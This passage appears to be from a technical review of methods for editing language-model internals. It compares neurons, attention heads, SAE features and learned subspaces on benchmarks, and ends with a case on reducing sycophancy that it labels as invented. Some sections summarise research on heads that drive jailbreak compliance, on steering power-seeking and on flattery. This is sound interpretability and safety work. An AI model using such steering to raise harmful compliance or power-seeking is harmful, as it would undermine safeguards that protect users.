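The mask and DAS also have versions whose training penalises changes to other attributes. All scores in the table are percentages. The first two score columns average cause and isolation over all five kinds of item, and the last two cover only cities absent from the methods' training data.

| Patched part | Average, new items | Average, new prompts | Cities: cause | Cities: isolation |
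|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Probe subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Selected coordinates, trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| DAS, trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Several of these methods did no better on average than making no edit. The SAE's city scores average 52.8%, close to the 56.8% for selected coordinates, but the SAE edit usually leaves every answer unchanged, including the one it should change, while the coordinate edit changes its target most of the time and also spoils nearly half of the other answers.

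Training for isolation raised DAS's isolation score on cities by 38 points and lowered its cause score by 16. The same training raised the isolation score for coordinates selected by a mask by only 11 points. If the coordinates were good units, the mask should have selected the ones that carry the target and left out the rest. The larger gain for DAS suggests that the attributes can be separated to a considerable degree, but along directions other than the coordinates.

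Patching more directions generally raises the cause score and lowers the isolation score. DAS trained for isolation could reach a high average of the two scores while patching a subspace with only 4% of the residual stream's dimensions.

When editing the country of a new city, this version of DAS had a cause score of 66% and an isolation score of 83%, compared with 84% and 30% for plain DAS. The isolation score is an average over five other attributes, so one of them could have fared much worse than 83%. For example, if the continent, time zone, latitude and longitude each survived 95% of the time, the average would still be 83% if the language survived only about a third of the time. Someone who wants to change Paris's country without changing its language would therefore need the separate score for language.

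Verbs provide a more extreme example. When Huang and colleagues tried to change the past tense of a new verb without changing its meaning, pronunciation or third-person form, DAS had a cause score of 92% and an isolation score of 12%. With training for isolation, the scores were 1% and 88%. The averages are close, at 52% and 45%, even though the first edit usually changes the verb's other properties too and the second almost never changes the past tense.

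This is probably because each of the 986 verbs in the benchmark has its own past tense. To turn "wrote" into "sang", a patch must carry enough information to identify the verb "sing", and the model can then use that information for the third-person form too. A city's continent has only six possible values, so a patch can change it without identifying the other city.

### The same selection method for every unit

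The comparison between coordinates and SAE features in this benchmark is not quite fair. Huang and colleagues chose the coordinates by the effect of patching them, but chose the SAE features by how well a classifier could predict the attribute from them. As the work on truthfulness showed, the best places to detect a property are often not the best places to change it. An SAE also reconstructs the vector imperfectly, which can disturb the model even if the features are well chosen.

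Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) removed the first of these problems in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained the same kind of mask over plain coordinates, principal components and SAE features, using the effect of patching in each case. They took the SAEs from public collections for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. DAS again learned its own subspace.

The benchmark includes the country, continent and language of a city. It also includes multiple-choice questions, where it treats the position of the correct answer and its letter as separate attributes. Suppose the correct answer to question 1 is the second option, labelled B, and the correct answer to question 2 is the fourth, labelled Z. Patching only the position from question 2 into question 1 should make the model give the letter of question 1's fourth option. Patching only the letter should make it answer "Z".

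Another task is two-digit addition, where the target is whether the model carries a one to the tens column. The table shows the percentage of patches that had the expected effect in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The multiple-choice rows use the easier half of a set of school science questions.

| Target | DAS | Plain coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
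| City's continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| City's country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| City's language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the answer | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Letter of the answer | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Carrying a one | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

DAS had the highest average in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and target that Mueller and colleagues scored this way. The exception was carrying a one in Gemma 2 2B, where every method performed at about chance. Plain coordinates had a higher average than SAE features in all 16 combinations that included both. At each method's best layer, coordinates led in 13 of the 16, and SAE features led by one point in the other three.

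An edit that does nothing would score about 50% on the city questions, because half of them concern the edited attribute and half concern another one. For edits to a city's country, DAS averaged only about 8 points above that baseline across layers, and plain coordinates averaged about 3 points above it. At their best layers, they scored 64% and 59% respectively.

Choosing the right layer can matter more than choosing the right unit. Replacing the whole vector moved the letter of the answer correctly in 68% of cases on average, but in 100% at the best layer. In many other layers, the vector holds both the position and the letter, so replacing all of it changes both. In layers where only one of them is present or still matters, replacing the whole vector is enough.

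These results do not show that single MLP neurons are better targets than SAE features, because the coordinates that Mueller and colleagues used for these tasks, like those of Huang and colleagues, belong to the residual stream. Nothing in the architecture sets these coordinates apart from other directions in the stream. Mueller and colleagues still call them neurons because they use the word for any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not a non-linear function acts on it.

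A mask over coordinates can still do fairly well because it can select many at once. If a property's direction spreads evenly over 4,096 coordinates, patching any half of them moves the property about halfway to its new value. Training the mask can then favour the coordinates where the target property differs more than the other attributes do. A good score for a mask therefore shows that some set of coordinates works, but not that any one of them carries a single property.

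Results from a later competition on the same benchmark suggest that DAS can be improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's two variants of DAS, which add a non-linear step during training. On cities in Llama 3.1, the simpler variant averaged 84% across layers for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, which was 9 to 12 points higher than DAS. Its best layer for country reached 79%, compared with 64% for DAS. It did not improve on DAS at carrying a one in addition.

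Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible non-linear method can appear to find a variable that the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels. They want more controls before accepting that the method isolates something the model uses. The simpler variant did about as well as the more flexible one on cities, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests the gain didn't depend on the extra flexibility.

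### Whole heads and parts of heads

One test in the benchmark is directly relevant to editing attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified four heads that reduce the score of the repeated name, here "John". These heads' outputs contain two signals, one for where the repeated name appears and one for which name it is.

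Mueller and colleagues tried to patch each signal without the other. They compared the edited model's preference between the two names with the prediction of a simple formula that treats the signals as separate. The table gives the mean squared error between the two, so lower is better.

| Patched part | Position of the name | Identity of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected coordinates within the heads | 2.22 | 2.35 |
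| DAS within the heads | 2.20 | 2.08 |

An exhaustive search found that the best assignment of whole heads to the signals was three for position and one for identity. The heads are therefore partly specialised, which an editor could use. But patching a learned part of the heads worked better for both signals, so whole heads still mix them to some extent. Selecting coordinates worked almost as well as DAS for position, but the gap was larger for identity.

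### Neurons for one task that harm another

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) edited MLP neurons. They looked for neurons that help or hinder a model on four kinds of multiple-choice question: recognising names, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

A model can choose the right letter by luck, so the researchers presented each multiple-choice question with its options in three different orders. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron raised the probability of the correct option relative to the other three, and added up the estimates over the three orders and five example questions. They discarded neurons that helped on some examples and hindered on others. They then doubled the activations of the helpful neurons and silenced the harmful ones to improve performance,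 and did the reverse to reduce it.

Editing 100 neurons, about 0.03% of those in LLaMA 2-7B, reduced accuracy by an average of 51% of its original value. Increases were smaller, at 17%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues tried several mixtures of helpful and harmful neurons and reported the best. But editing random neurons had almost no effect in either direction, so the selection clearly found neurons that affect accuracy.

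To see whether such edits are selective, Li and colleagues chose separate sets for sentiment and commonsense reasoning in LLaMA 2-7B and tested each set on both tasks. The sets were larger this time, with 1,200 neurons for sentiment and 500 for commonsense reasoning. The model began with an accuracy of 56% on each task. Applying the relative changes they report gives roughly these accuracies:

| Neurons edited to improve performance | Sentiment | Commonsense reasoning |
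|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| Chosen for sentiment | 62% | 49% |
| Chosen for commonsense reasoning | 46% | 62% |

The edit for commonsense reasoning reduced performance on sentiment more than it improved performance on commonsense reasoning, even though Li and colleagues had restricted the sets to neurons that their method had found for only one task. Such neurons can evidently still affect other tasks.

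The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. With 100 questions per task, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 5 points if the three orderings of each question count as one observation. The comparison also lacks a control set of 500 or 1,200 random neurons, and doubling or silencing that many neurons might do some damage whatever their role.

The neurons that Li and colleagues left out of this test can greatly reduce accuracy on their own. The researchers took 100 neurons that their method had found for at least two tasks, and used them to reduce performance on all four. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, relative to the original, beside the loss from neurons chosen separately for each task.

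| Model | 100 shared neurons | Neurons chosen for each task |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 38.5% | 51.4% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 14.5% | 33.0% |

In Baichuan 2-7B, editing a single set of neurons harmed performance on every task nearly as much as editing a set chosen for that task. Li and colleagues interpret the shared neurons as supporting abilities that several language tasks require. However, the four tasks also share a format, with instructions, a worked example and four lettered options. The neurons could be helping the model answer in that format, like the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment whose activations barely depended on the city. Testing the same neurons on questions without options would help distinguish these explanations.

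Li and colleagues excluded the neurons shared between tasks and found that editing the rest to reduce performance on one task mostly harmed that task. Edits meant to improve performance affected other tasks less predictably, sometimes helping and sometimes harming them. Anyone who has checked that silencing some neurons doesn't harm other tasks should therefore check again before amplifying them.

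### Raising the wrong answers along with the right one

Some side effects come from how an editing method scores neurons. QRNCA, an earlier method, scores neurons by how much they raise the probability of the correct answer among all the tokens in the vocabulary. A neuron that makes all four answer letters more likely will therefore score well, even though it doesn't help the model choose between them.

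Li and colleagues found this effect when they tried to improve performance. Editing the neurons chosen by QRNCA raised the probability of the correct option by 139% and of the wrong ones by 106%. If the correct option started at 0.20 and a wrong one at 0.25, these increases would bring them to about 0.48 and 0.52, and the model would still choose the wrong option. The added probability comes from the rest of the vocabulary.

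Editing the helpful neurons chosen by the paper's own method, which compares the correct option only with the other three, raised the correct option by 155% and lowered the wrong ones by 23%. So part of the interference disappeared even though the edited components were still neurons. An objective that includes the answers the edit shouldn't raise can find better neurons, just as training for isolation improved DAS.

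### Style and truthfulness in the same heads

Editing heads for one purpose can also spoil what they do for another. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model edited to write like Shakespeare. The edit gave the model an old-fashioned style but also made it answer a question falsely. When asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans, it replied that fowls could.

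To find the cause, Shen and colleagues selected heads by probe accuracy, as in ITI, once for style and once for truth. Some heads were in both selections. For each head, they calculated the average difference in activation between the two styles, and between true and false answers. In the heads selected both times, these two differences pointed in more similar, or more opposite, directions than in other heads.

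The evidence for the difference is moderate. The paper reports a t-statistic of 2.71 and a p-value of 0.0011, but that t-statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of at least about 0.007. Either p-value would make chance an unlikely explanation.

Shen and colleagues also found that a style direction in one head was nearly perpendicular to a truth direction in another, but this is weak evidence about interference between heads. They compared the vectors before the heads' output matrices mapped them into the residual stream. The coordinates inside each head are arbitrary, so the angle between vectors from different heads is arbitrary too. The angle between directions in the same head doesn't have this problem, because rotating the head's coordinates leaves that angle unchanged.

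A small calculation shows when interference within a head is avoidable. Let s and t be the directions for style and truth, each with a length of 1, and let c be their cosine similarity. Adding αs to the head's output changes the two readouts by

style: α

truth: αc

If c is −0.5 and α is 2, the style readout rises by 2 and the truth readout falls by 1. Shen and colleagues keep the style direction and remove from the truth direction the part that lies along it. With a single direction for each property, the new truth direction is

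t′ = t − cs

which is perpendicular to s. Adding βt′ as well brings the total changes to

style: α

truth: αc + β(1 − c²)

With β = 4/3, the truth readout returns to its original value and the style edit keeps its full strength. The projection allows a second edit to restore the truth readout without undoing the style edit. It would not protect truthfulness on its own, because the style edit still points partly against t.

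The repair needs a longer vector as the two directions get closer to opposite. Restoring truthfulness takes a vector of length about 1.2 when c is −0.5 and about 4.1 when c is −0.9. When c is −1, no repair is possible, because t′ is zero and any change in one readout produces an equal and opposite change in the other.

The actual method uses several directions per property and adjusts the strength of the edit for each token. Shen and colleagues report that it substantially reduces the loss of truthfulness. If so, at least part of the interference arose because the two properties shared heads but had different directions within them. Scaling or silencing those heads could not have changed one property without affecting the other.

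### Shared parts or related behaviours

Editing a component to change one behaviour can also change another, either because the component carries two unrelated properties or because both behaviours depend on the same property. A better choice of basis can separate the two behaviours only in the first case.

The city attributes are a useful test because some are related in the world and others are not. A city's country determines its continent, for example, but its continent doesn't determine its time zone. Yet patching the subspace that plain DAS found for the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. After training for isolation, DAS separated both the continent and the time zone from the other attributes fairly well, so the model can store closely related facts separably.

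Conversely, all five methods that used labels in training had difficulty separating latitude from longitude, even though neither determines the other. They had the same difficulty with country and language. The representations of latitude and longitude may overlap because the model writes both as numbers in the same format, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

Huang and colleagues found that editing either the country or the language affected the other. A shared representation explains this better than a one-way calculation, at least for the vector they edited. If the model first retrieved the country and then derived the language from it, editing the language would leave the country unchanged.

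Two properties may still be separable even if several methods fail to separate them. All five methods edited a linear part of the same vector, at the last token of the city's name. The variants of DAS in the later competition were much better at isolating countries and languages in Llama 3.1. So some of the interference left by DAS probably came from failing to find the right subspace, provided that the variants isolate something the model really uses.

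How well an edit isolates one attribute also depends on the layer. When Huang and colleagues used DAS trained for isolation to change a city's country, the cause score was already fairly high at layer 8, but the isolation score was only about 0.5 there and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. An editor who cannot separate two attributes in one layer may be able to separate them several layers later, after the model has processed the name further.

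The results for commonsense reasoning and sentiment could reflect either of two kinds of interference. The edited neurons might each carry several properties, only one of which matters for commonsense reasoning, or the two tasks might use the same property in opposite ways. For example, a tendency to read beyond the literal wording could help with a commonsense question but mislead the model about a plain film review. Learning a subspace for one task while penalising changes to the other would help to distinguish these possibilities. If this failed in several layers, a shared property would become the more likely explanation.

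Output language is easier to change in isolation, because most texts are in one language at a time. A neuron that is active only on French text has an activation near zero on English text, so silencing it there changes almost nothing. That would explain why silencing the French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found did so little harm to other text. The attributes of a city are harder to separate, since the model may have all of them in the same vector whenever the city's name appears. But in a larger model, where one French neuron has little effect, an editor would need to silence more of them, and each additional one could cause side effects.

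Whether a change elsewhere is a fault also depends on the editor's purpose. If an edit moves Paris to Japan and the model then places Paris in Asia, the isolation score counts "Asia" as an error, because the benchmark tests whether a method can change the country without changing the continent. Someone who wanted the model to reason consistently about an imaginary Paris would count "Europe" as the error, and would prefer an edit with a lower isolation score for continents.

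## How to choose what to edit

An editor has to decide which part of the model to change, how to find it, what edit to make and how strong to make it. These decisions depend on each other. For example, a method for finding heads worth silencing may miss the heads worth steering, and an edit that works at full strength may do almost nothing at half strength.

### The unit

| Unit | What has to be true of the model | What the editor needs |
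|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | The property lines up with the neuron, the neuron does little else where the edit applies, and no other neuron supplies the same signal | Examples with and without the behaviour, to find the neuron |
| Group of neurons | The property may be spread out, but only over neurons that do little else | The same examples, and a second set to decide how many neurons to include |
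| Whole head | Everything the head writes on the relevant inputs serves the target | Examples with and without the behaviour, to find the head |
| Direction within a head | The target passes through the head and has its own direction there | Labelled examples, to find the head and estimate the direction |
| Direction in the residual stream | The property has its own direction at some layer | Labelled examples, to estimate the direction and choose the layer |

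Estimating a direction takes extra work, and how much depends on the method. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) distinguishes between methods that only average activations over examples, methods that train a probe or another small model, and methods that change the language model's weights.

Editing a direction in the residual stream requires fewer assumptions than editing a single neuron or attention head. The direction doesn't have to line up with any coordinate, and any number of components can write to it. If forty neurons hold copies of one feature, silencing one leaves the other thirty-nine active. But all forty add to the same stream, so one subtraction there can remove their combined contribution, although later layers may still rebuild the feature from other information.

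If a property appears only in one kind of text, such as French, silencing neurons can leave other text almost unchanged, whereas a constant steering vector changes the model's activations at every token.

In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) compared several places to edit in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. At each place, they added a multiple of the difference between average activations on examples with and without a behaviour. The table shows some of the results. A language model rated power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the last two columns give the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

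| Place of the edit | Llama: power-seeking when promoted | Llama: power-seeking when suppressed | Llama: true and informative | Gemma: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.83 | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| Residual stream after a layer | 2.49 | 1.33 | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Outputs of selected heads | 2.62 | 1.29 | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| MLP output | 2.15 | 1.79 | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Input to the attention block | 2.91 | 1.32 | 82.3% | 90.5% |
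| Queries and values of selected heads | 3.11 | 1.25 | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Editing the residual stream after a layer worked better than editing head outputs in ten of the 16 combinations of model and score, worse in five and equally well in one. Neither is reliably better, so it makes sense to try both. The comparison didn't include edits to single neurons. The scores measure only the target behaviour, so they don't show which edit has fewer side effects.

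Editing a direction in the residual stream seems a sensible default, because it requires the fewest assumptions about how the model arranges its features. Anyone who prefers to edit neurons or heads should check that doing so works better for their task.

### The selection rule

Suppose an editor has 300 prompts and wants to rank the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter model. The cost depends heavily on the rule.

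| Rule | What it measures | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Whether a probe can read the property from the head | 300 forward passes |
| Output alignment | Whether editing the head would push the next word the right way | 300 forward passes |
| Gradient attribution | The estimated effect of changing the head | 600 forward and 300 backward passes |
| Ablation sweep | The actual effect of removing the head on its own | 307,500 forward passes |
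| Learned mask | Which heads work best together under the chosen edit | 300 forward and 300 backward passes, repeated throughout training |

Ablating each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B separately would take about 138 million forward passes, so it is more practical to choose a shortlist by gradient attribution and ablate only those neurons.

Each rule can fail in a predictable way. Probe accuracy can favour heads whose output the model does not use. An ablation sweep can miss heads that other heads compensate for when they are removed. Gradient attribution can miss the same heads, and it also introduces estimation error. Output alignment measures only a head's direct effect on the next word, so it undervalues heads that work through later layers. A learned mask can find heads that work well together, and its training can penalise side effects, but it can also fit chance patterns in the training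 examples.

The gain from learning the selection can also be small, as it was with Yin and colleagues' scaling factors.

#### Heads that push towards a good opening

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) compared probe accuracy with output alignment. Its five-step method is meant to help models solve more mathematics problems when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

1. Run the model on a set of problems, mark each answer right or wrong, and record every head's output at the last token of the prompt.
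2. For each head, subtract its average output before wrong answers from its average output before right ones. Scale the difference to one standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, as in ITI.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, subtract how often it opens a wrong reply from how often it opens a right one.
4. Multiply each of these differences by the amount that the head's vector would directly add to that token's score, and sum the results. This sum is the head's alignment score.
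5. Add a multiple of the vector to each of the eight heads with the highest scores, choosing only from a few late layers.

Suppose "To" opens 60% of correct replies and 20% of wrong ones, while a dollar sign opens 10% of correct replies and 50% of wrong ones. The differences are 0.4 for "To" and −0.4 for the dollar sign. A head whose vector adds 3 to the score of "To" and 1 to the dollar sign's gets 0.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. A head that adds 3 to both gets 0, no matter how accurate its probe is.

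Dutta and colleagues used up to 1,600 problems to find the directions and rank the heads, and another 300 to choose the layers and the strength. For the probe-based rule, they also edited eight heads and reported the best result from a range of strengths. The table shows accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and test | No edit | Heads with the best probes | Heads with the best alignment |
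|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 44.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

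Editing the heads whose probes performed best reduced accuracy in eight of the nine cases. This result does not show how much the selection rule matters, because those heads could come from any layer, while the alignment rule chose only from late ones. An edit in an early layer disturbs every layer after it, so the choice of layers could account for much of the difference between the two rules.

A fairer test compared the best-aligned heads with random heads from the same layers. On MATH-500, accuracy was 45.0% with the chosen heads, 41.1% with random ones and 40.8% with no edit. (Dutta and colleagues report both this unedited figure and the slightly different one in the table.) Choosing heads by alignment therefore seems to help, but the gain over random heads is only about 20 of 500 problems, much smaller than the gaps in the main results.

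There is clearer evidence that the direction matters than that the choice of heads does. In one GSM8K test, Llama scored 65.0% unedited and 82.9% with the edit, but reversing the direction's sign reduced accuracy to 46.8%.

After the edit, the models tend to open with "To" and write a short derivation before answering. The average length of Llama's replies on GSM8K rose from 93 tokens to 143. An ordinary prompt asking Llama to reason step by step gave 83.4%, almost the same as the edit's 83.7%. The model could already solve these problems, and the edit apparently switched it from stating an answer to working one out. Starting each reply with "To", without editing any heads, would be a good control.

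#### Heads that do not improve reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues found no such improvement in their tiny model trained on number puzzles. They tested it on 256 held-out problems, varying how many heads they edited, up to all 22, and how they calculated the directions. Each row below compares results on the same problems with and without the edit.

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
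|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, best case | 5 | 4 |
| Trained directly to produce right answers, best case | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

All three results are consistent with chance. If an edit were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 7 would occur about a third of the time. However, a test of this size could miss a small benefit, since even five corrections and no spoiled answers would give a p-value of 0.06.

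A separate test on 512 problems compared editing random heads with editing the heads whose average outputs differed most between right and wrong attempts. Neither choice led to consistent improvement. Ranking heads by this difference is not the same as ranking them by probe accuracy, though both are ways to find heads that carry information about correctness.

The conflict with *COMPASS* is probably smaller than it looks. The larger models could answer better by showing their work, but the prompt discouraged it. The small model already writes out every calculation and every return from a dead end, and gets about 71% of its problems right, so a fixed vector has no obvious better mode to switch on. The difference in size may also matter. Neither study tests these explanations.

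Before choosing what to edit, it helps to check whether the model can already produce the intended behaviour. If changing the prompt produces it, a fixed direction has a good chance of producing it too, and looking for heads that favour the behaviour's opening words is a reasonable start. A better rule for choosing what to edit is unlikely to help if no prompt produces the behaviour.

#### Cheap rankings checked by ablation

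Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, looked for heads that make a model comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to overcome the model's refusal. The wrappers drew attention away from the request equally whether the model complied or refused, so how much a head attended to the wrapper would have been a poor guide to which heads to edit.

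They then tried three rankings of heads that needed little compute, along with a direct ablation sweep, and tested the results on new prompts. The simplest of the three rankings, which used differences in the size of each head's output, worked best. Silencing its top heads reduced harmful compliance and left behaviour on harmless requests close to normal. So a crude ranking can be good enough if the editor confirms the result by making the actual edit on new inputs.

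### The operation and its strength

Editing a head's queries changes which tokens it attends to, while editing its values changes what it writes. Suppose a head gives tokens i and j the attention weights Aᵢ and Aⱼ. If kᵢ and kⱼ are their keys and d is the number of dimensions in the head, adding αq to the query multiplies the ratio Aᵢ/Aⱼ by

exp(α q · (kᵢ − kⱼ) ÷ √d)

If two tokens start with equal attention and the exponent is 1, their shares become 73% and 27%, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. By contrast, adding αv to every value vector adds exactly αv to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1. The derivation leaves out rotary position encoding for simplicity.

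Steering the input to the attention block changes the queries and values together, at the same strength. Torop and colleagues found that the queries tolerated three to eight times as much steering as the values, so a single strength low enough for the values leaves much of the queries' potential unused. Steering the queries, the values, or both at separate strengths gave the best result in 13 of 16 comparisons. Steering both has two strengths to tune, and so more chances of finding a good setting.

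Whether to steer a head's queries or its values depends on where the useful information is. On multiple-choice questions about truth, Llama scored 84.4% with query steering and 79.0% with value steering. When it wrote its own answers, query steering made 65.8% of them true and informative, compared with 83.1% for value steering. Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering works well on multiple choice because the correct answer is already in the prompt, so the heads only have to attend to it.

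The strength of an edit can also change the outcome in ways that are hard to predict. Gautam and colleagues multiplied the outputs of attention heads that mattered for jailbreaks by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, with weak and inconsistent effects on compliance. Removing the same kind of heads completely had a much larger effect.

A threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose a model complies whenever some internal score is above 0, the score is 1.5, and one head adds 2 to it. Halving the head's output lowers the score to 0.5, so the model still complies. Removing the head lowers it to −0.5, so the model refuses. Doubling the head's output raises the score to 3.5, and the model still complies. The head would therefore look unimportant in a test at half strength.

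An editor who finds heads by ablation but then only weakens them, to limit side effects, may lose most of the benefit. Huang warns that the effect of removing a whole subspace may not predict the effect of moving a short distance within it. Tests should therefore use the same operation and strength as the planned edit.

Comparisons between edits also need a common scale. In ITI, the strength α applies to each head, so editing 16 heads at one value of α can disturb the stream about twice as much as editing eight. When Dutta and colleagues compared layers, they matched the total

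dose = α × (sum of the lengths of the vectors that the heads add at α = 1)

Llama scored 83.7% on GSM8K with eight heads edited, 75.1% with one and 65.0% with none. Part of the drop from eight heads to one could come from the smaller total edit.

Torop and colleagues searched for the largest strength that left no more than 3% of replies ungrammatical or incoherent, then tested ten strengths up to that limit. Coherence is a weak test, however, and a limit on the loss of performance elsewhere would be more useful. Huang notes that ITI raised prediction error on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41, a 28% increase in perplexity.

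### An invented case: reducing flattery

This case and its results are invented. An assistant with eight billion parameters too often agrees with wrong answers that users suggest. Its developers measure this with the flattery gap, which Gautam and colleagues also use. The gap is the percentage of questions on which the model gives a wrong answer the user suggested, minus the percentage on which it gives that same answer without the suggestion. For this assistant, the gap is 40 percentage points.

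The developers use 600 questions to choose what to edit, 200 to set strengths and 400 for the final tests. They consider three edits:

- Silence 20 neurons, found by gradient attribution and confirmed by ablation.
- Silence 16 heads, found by an ablation sweep.
- Subtract one direction from the residual stream at layer 14, estimated from the difference between replies that give in to the user and replies that don't.

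Some evidence supports including the residual stream. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to resist users' suggestions, then patched a single residual activation from the middle of that model into the original. On questions where only the fine-tuned model resisted the suggestion, the patch recovered 78% of the fine-tuned model's advantage. However, they replaced the whole activation and did not test whether one fixed direction would be enough.

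The developers then run several controls. They edit random neurons and heads from the same layers, and random directions at layer 14, keeping the total change to the residual stream the same. They replace the chosen activations with values from other questions, with and without a user's suggestion. They also train an edit for each chosen unit and an equally flexible edit for other neurons, other heads or another layer.

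To see whether the edits generalise, they rephrase the prompts and test another kind of flattery, excessive praise for weak essays. Measures of flattery can disagree sharply. When Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B to keep its activations the same with and without the user's opinion, the gap fell from 45 points to −1. On a different test, the model still sided with the user 81% of the time, down from 92%, where 50% means no flattery. Fine-tuning on the model's outputs instead reduced the gap only to 41 points but lowered the second measure to 46%.

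Finally, the developers measure accuracy in mathematics and how often the model accepts a user's suggestion when it is correct.

| Test (unedited result) | 20 neurons | 16 heads | One direction | Claim supported or defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery gap on new questions (40) | 31 | 18 | 15 | Supports the claim that each edit reduces flattery |
| Gap with random parts or directions (40) | 39 | 34 | 39 | Supports the claim that the choice matters |
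| Gap with values from questions without a suggestion (40) | 39 | 25 | 20 | Supports the claim that the heads and the direction carry the signal, defeats it for the neurons |
| Gap with values from questions with a suggestion (40) | 40 | 38 | 39 | Defeats the objection that any replacement would reduce the gap |
| Gap with a trained edit, chosen place (40) | 27 | 12 | 10 | Supports the claim that training can strengthen each edit |
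| Gap with a trained edit, elsewhere (40) | 28 | 13 | 11 | Defeats the claim that success shows where flattery is located |
| Gap on rephrased prompts (40) | 38 | 21 | 17 | Defeats the claim that the neuron edit generalises |
| Excessive praise for essays (60%) | 59% | 52% | 41% | Defeats the claim that any of the edits removes flattery in general |
| Accuracy in mathematics (70%) | 70% | 66% | 69% | Weakens the claim that the head edit is selective |
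| Correct suggestions accepted (90%) | 88% | 71% | 86% | Defeats the claim that the head edit is selective |

Silencing the selected neurons reduces the gap, while silencing random neurons does not. But giving the selected neurons natural values from questions without a suggestion has almost no effect (third row). Setting them to zero therefore probably disturbs a signal that is present whether or not the user suggests anything, like the constant signal Yavuz found in his capital-city neurons. The effect of silencing also nearly disappears when the wording changes.

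The heads and the direction both carry a signal about the user's suggestion, and the model uses that signal. The developers could still deploy either edit, but they can't conclude that flattery depends only on those heads and that direction, because trained edits elsewhere work just as well.

With 400 questions, each gap has a margin of error of about five points, so gaps of 18 and 15 are too close to tell the two edits apart. The edits differ clearly in the last row, where the head edit makes the model resist users in general, including those who are right.

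How much this matters depends on how often users are wrong. Suppose a share w of their suggestions are wrong, and the edits do not change the model's answers when nobody suggests anything. The net change in correct answers, in percentage points, is then

heads: 22w − 19(1 − w)

direction: 25w − 4(1 − w)

Silencing the heads increases the number of correct answers only if more than 46% of users' suggestions are wrong, while subtracting the direction does so if more than 14% are. If 25% are wrong, silencing the heads loses about 9 correct answers per 100 suggestions, and subtracting the direction gains about 3.
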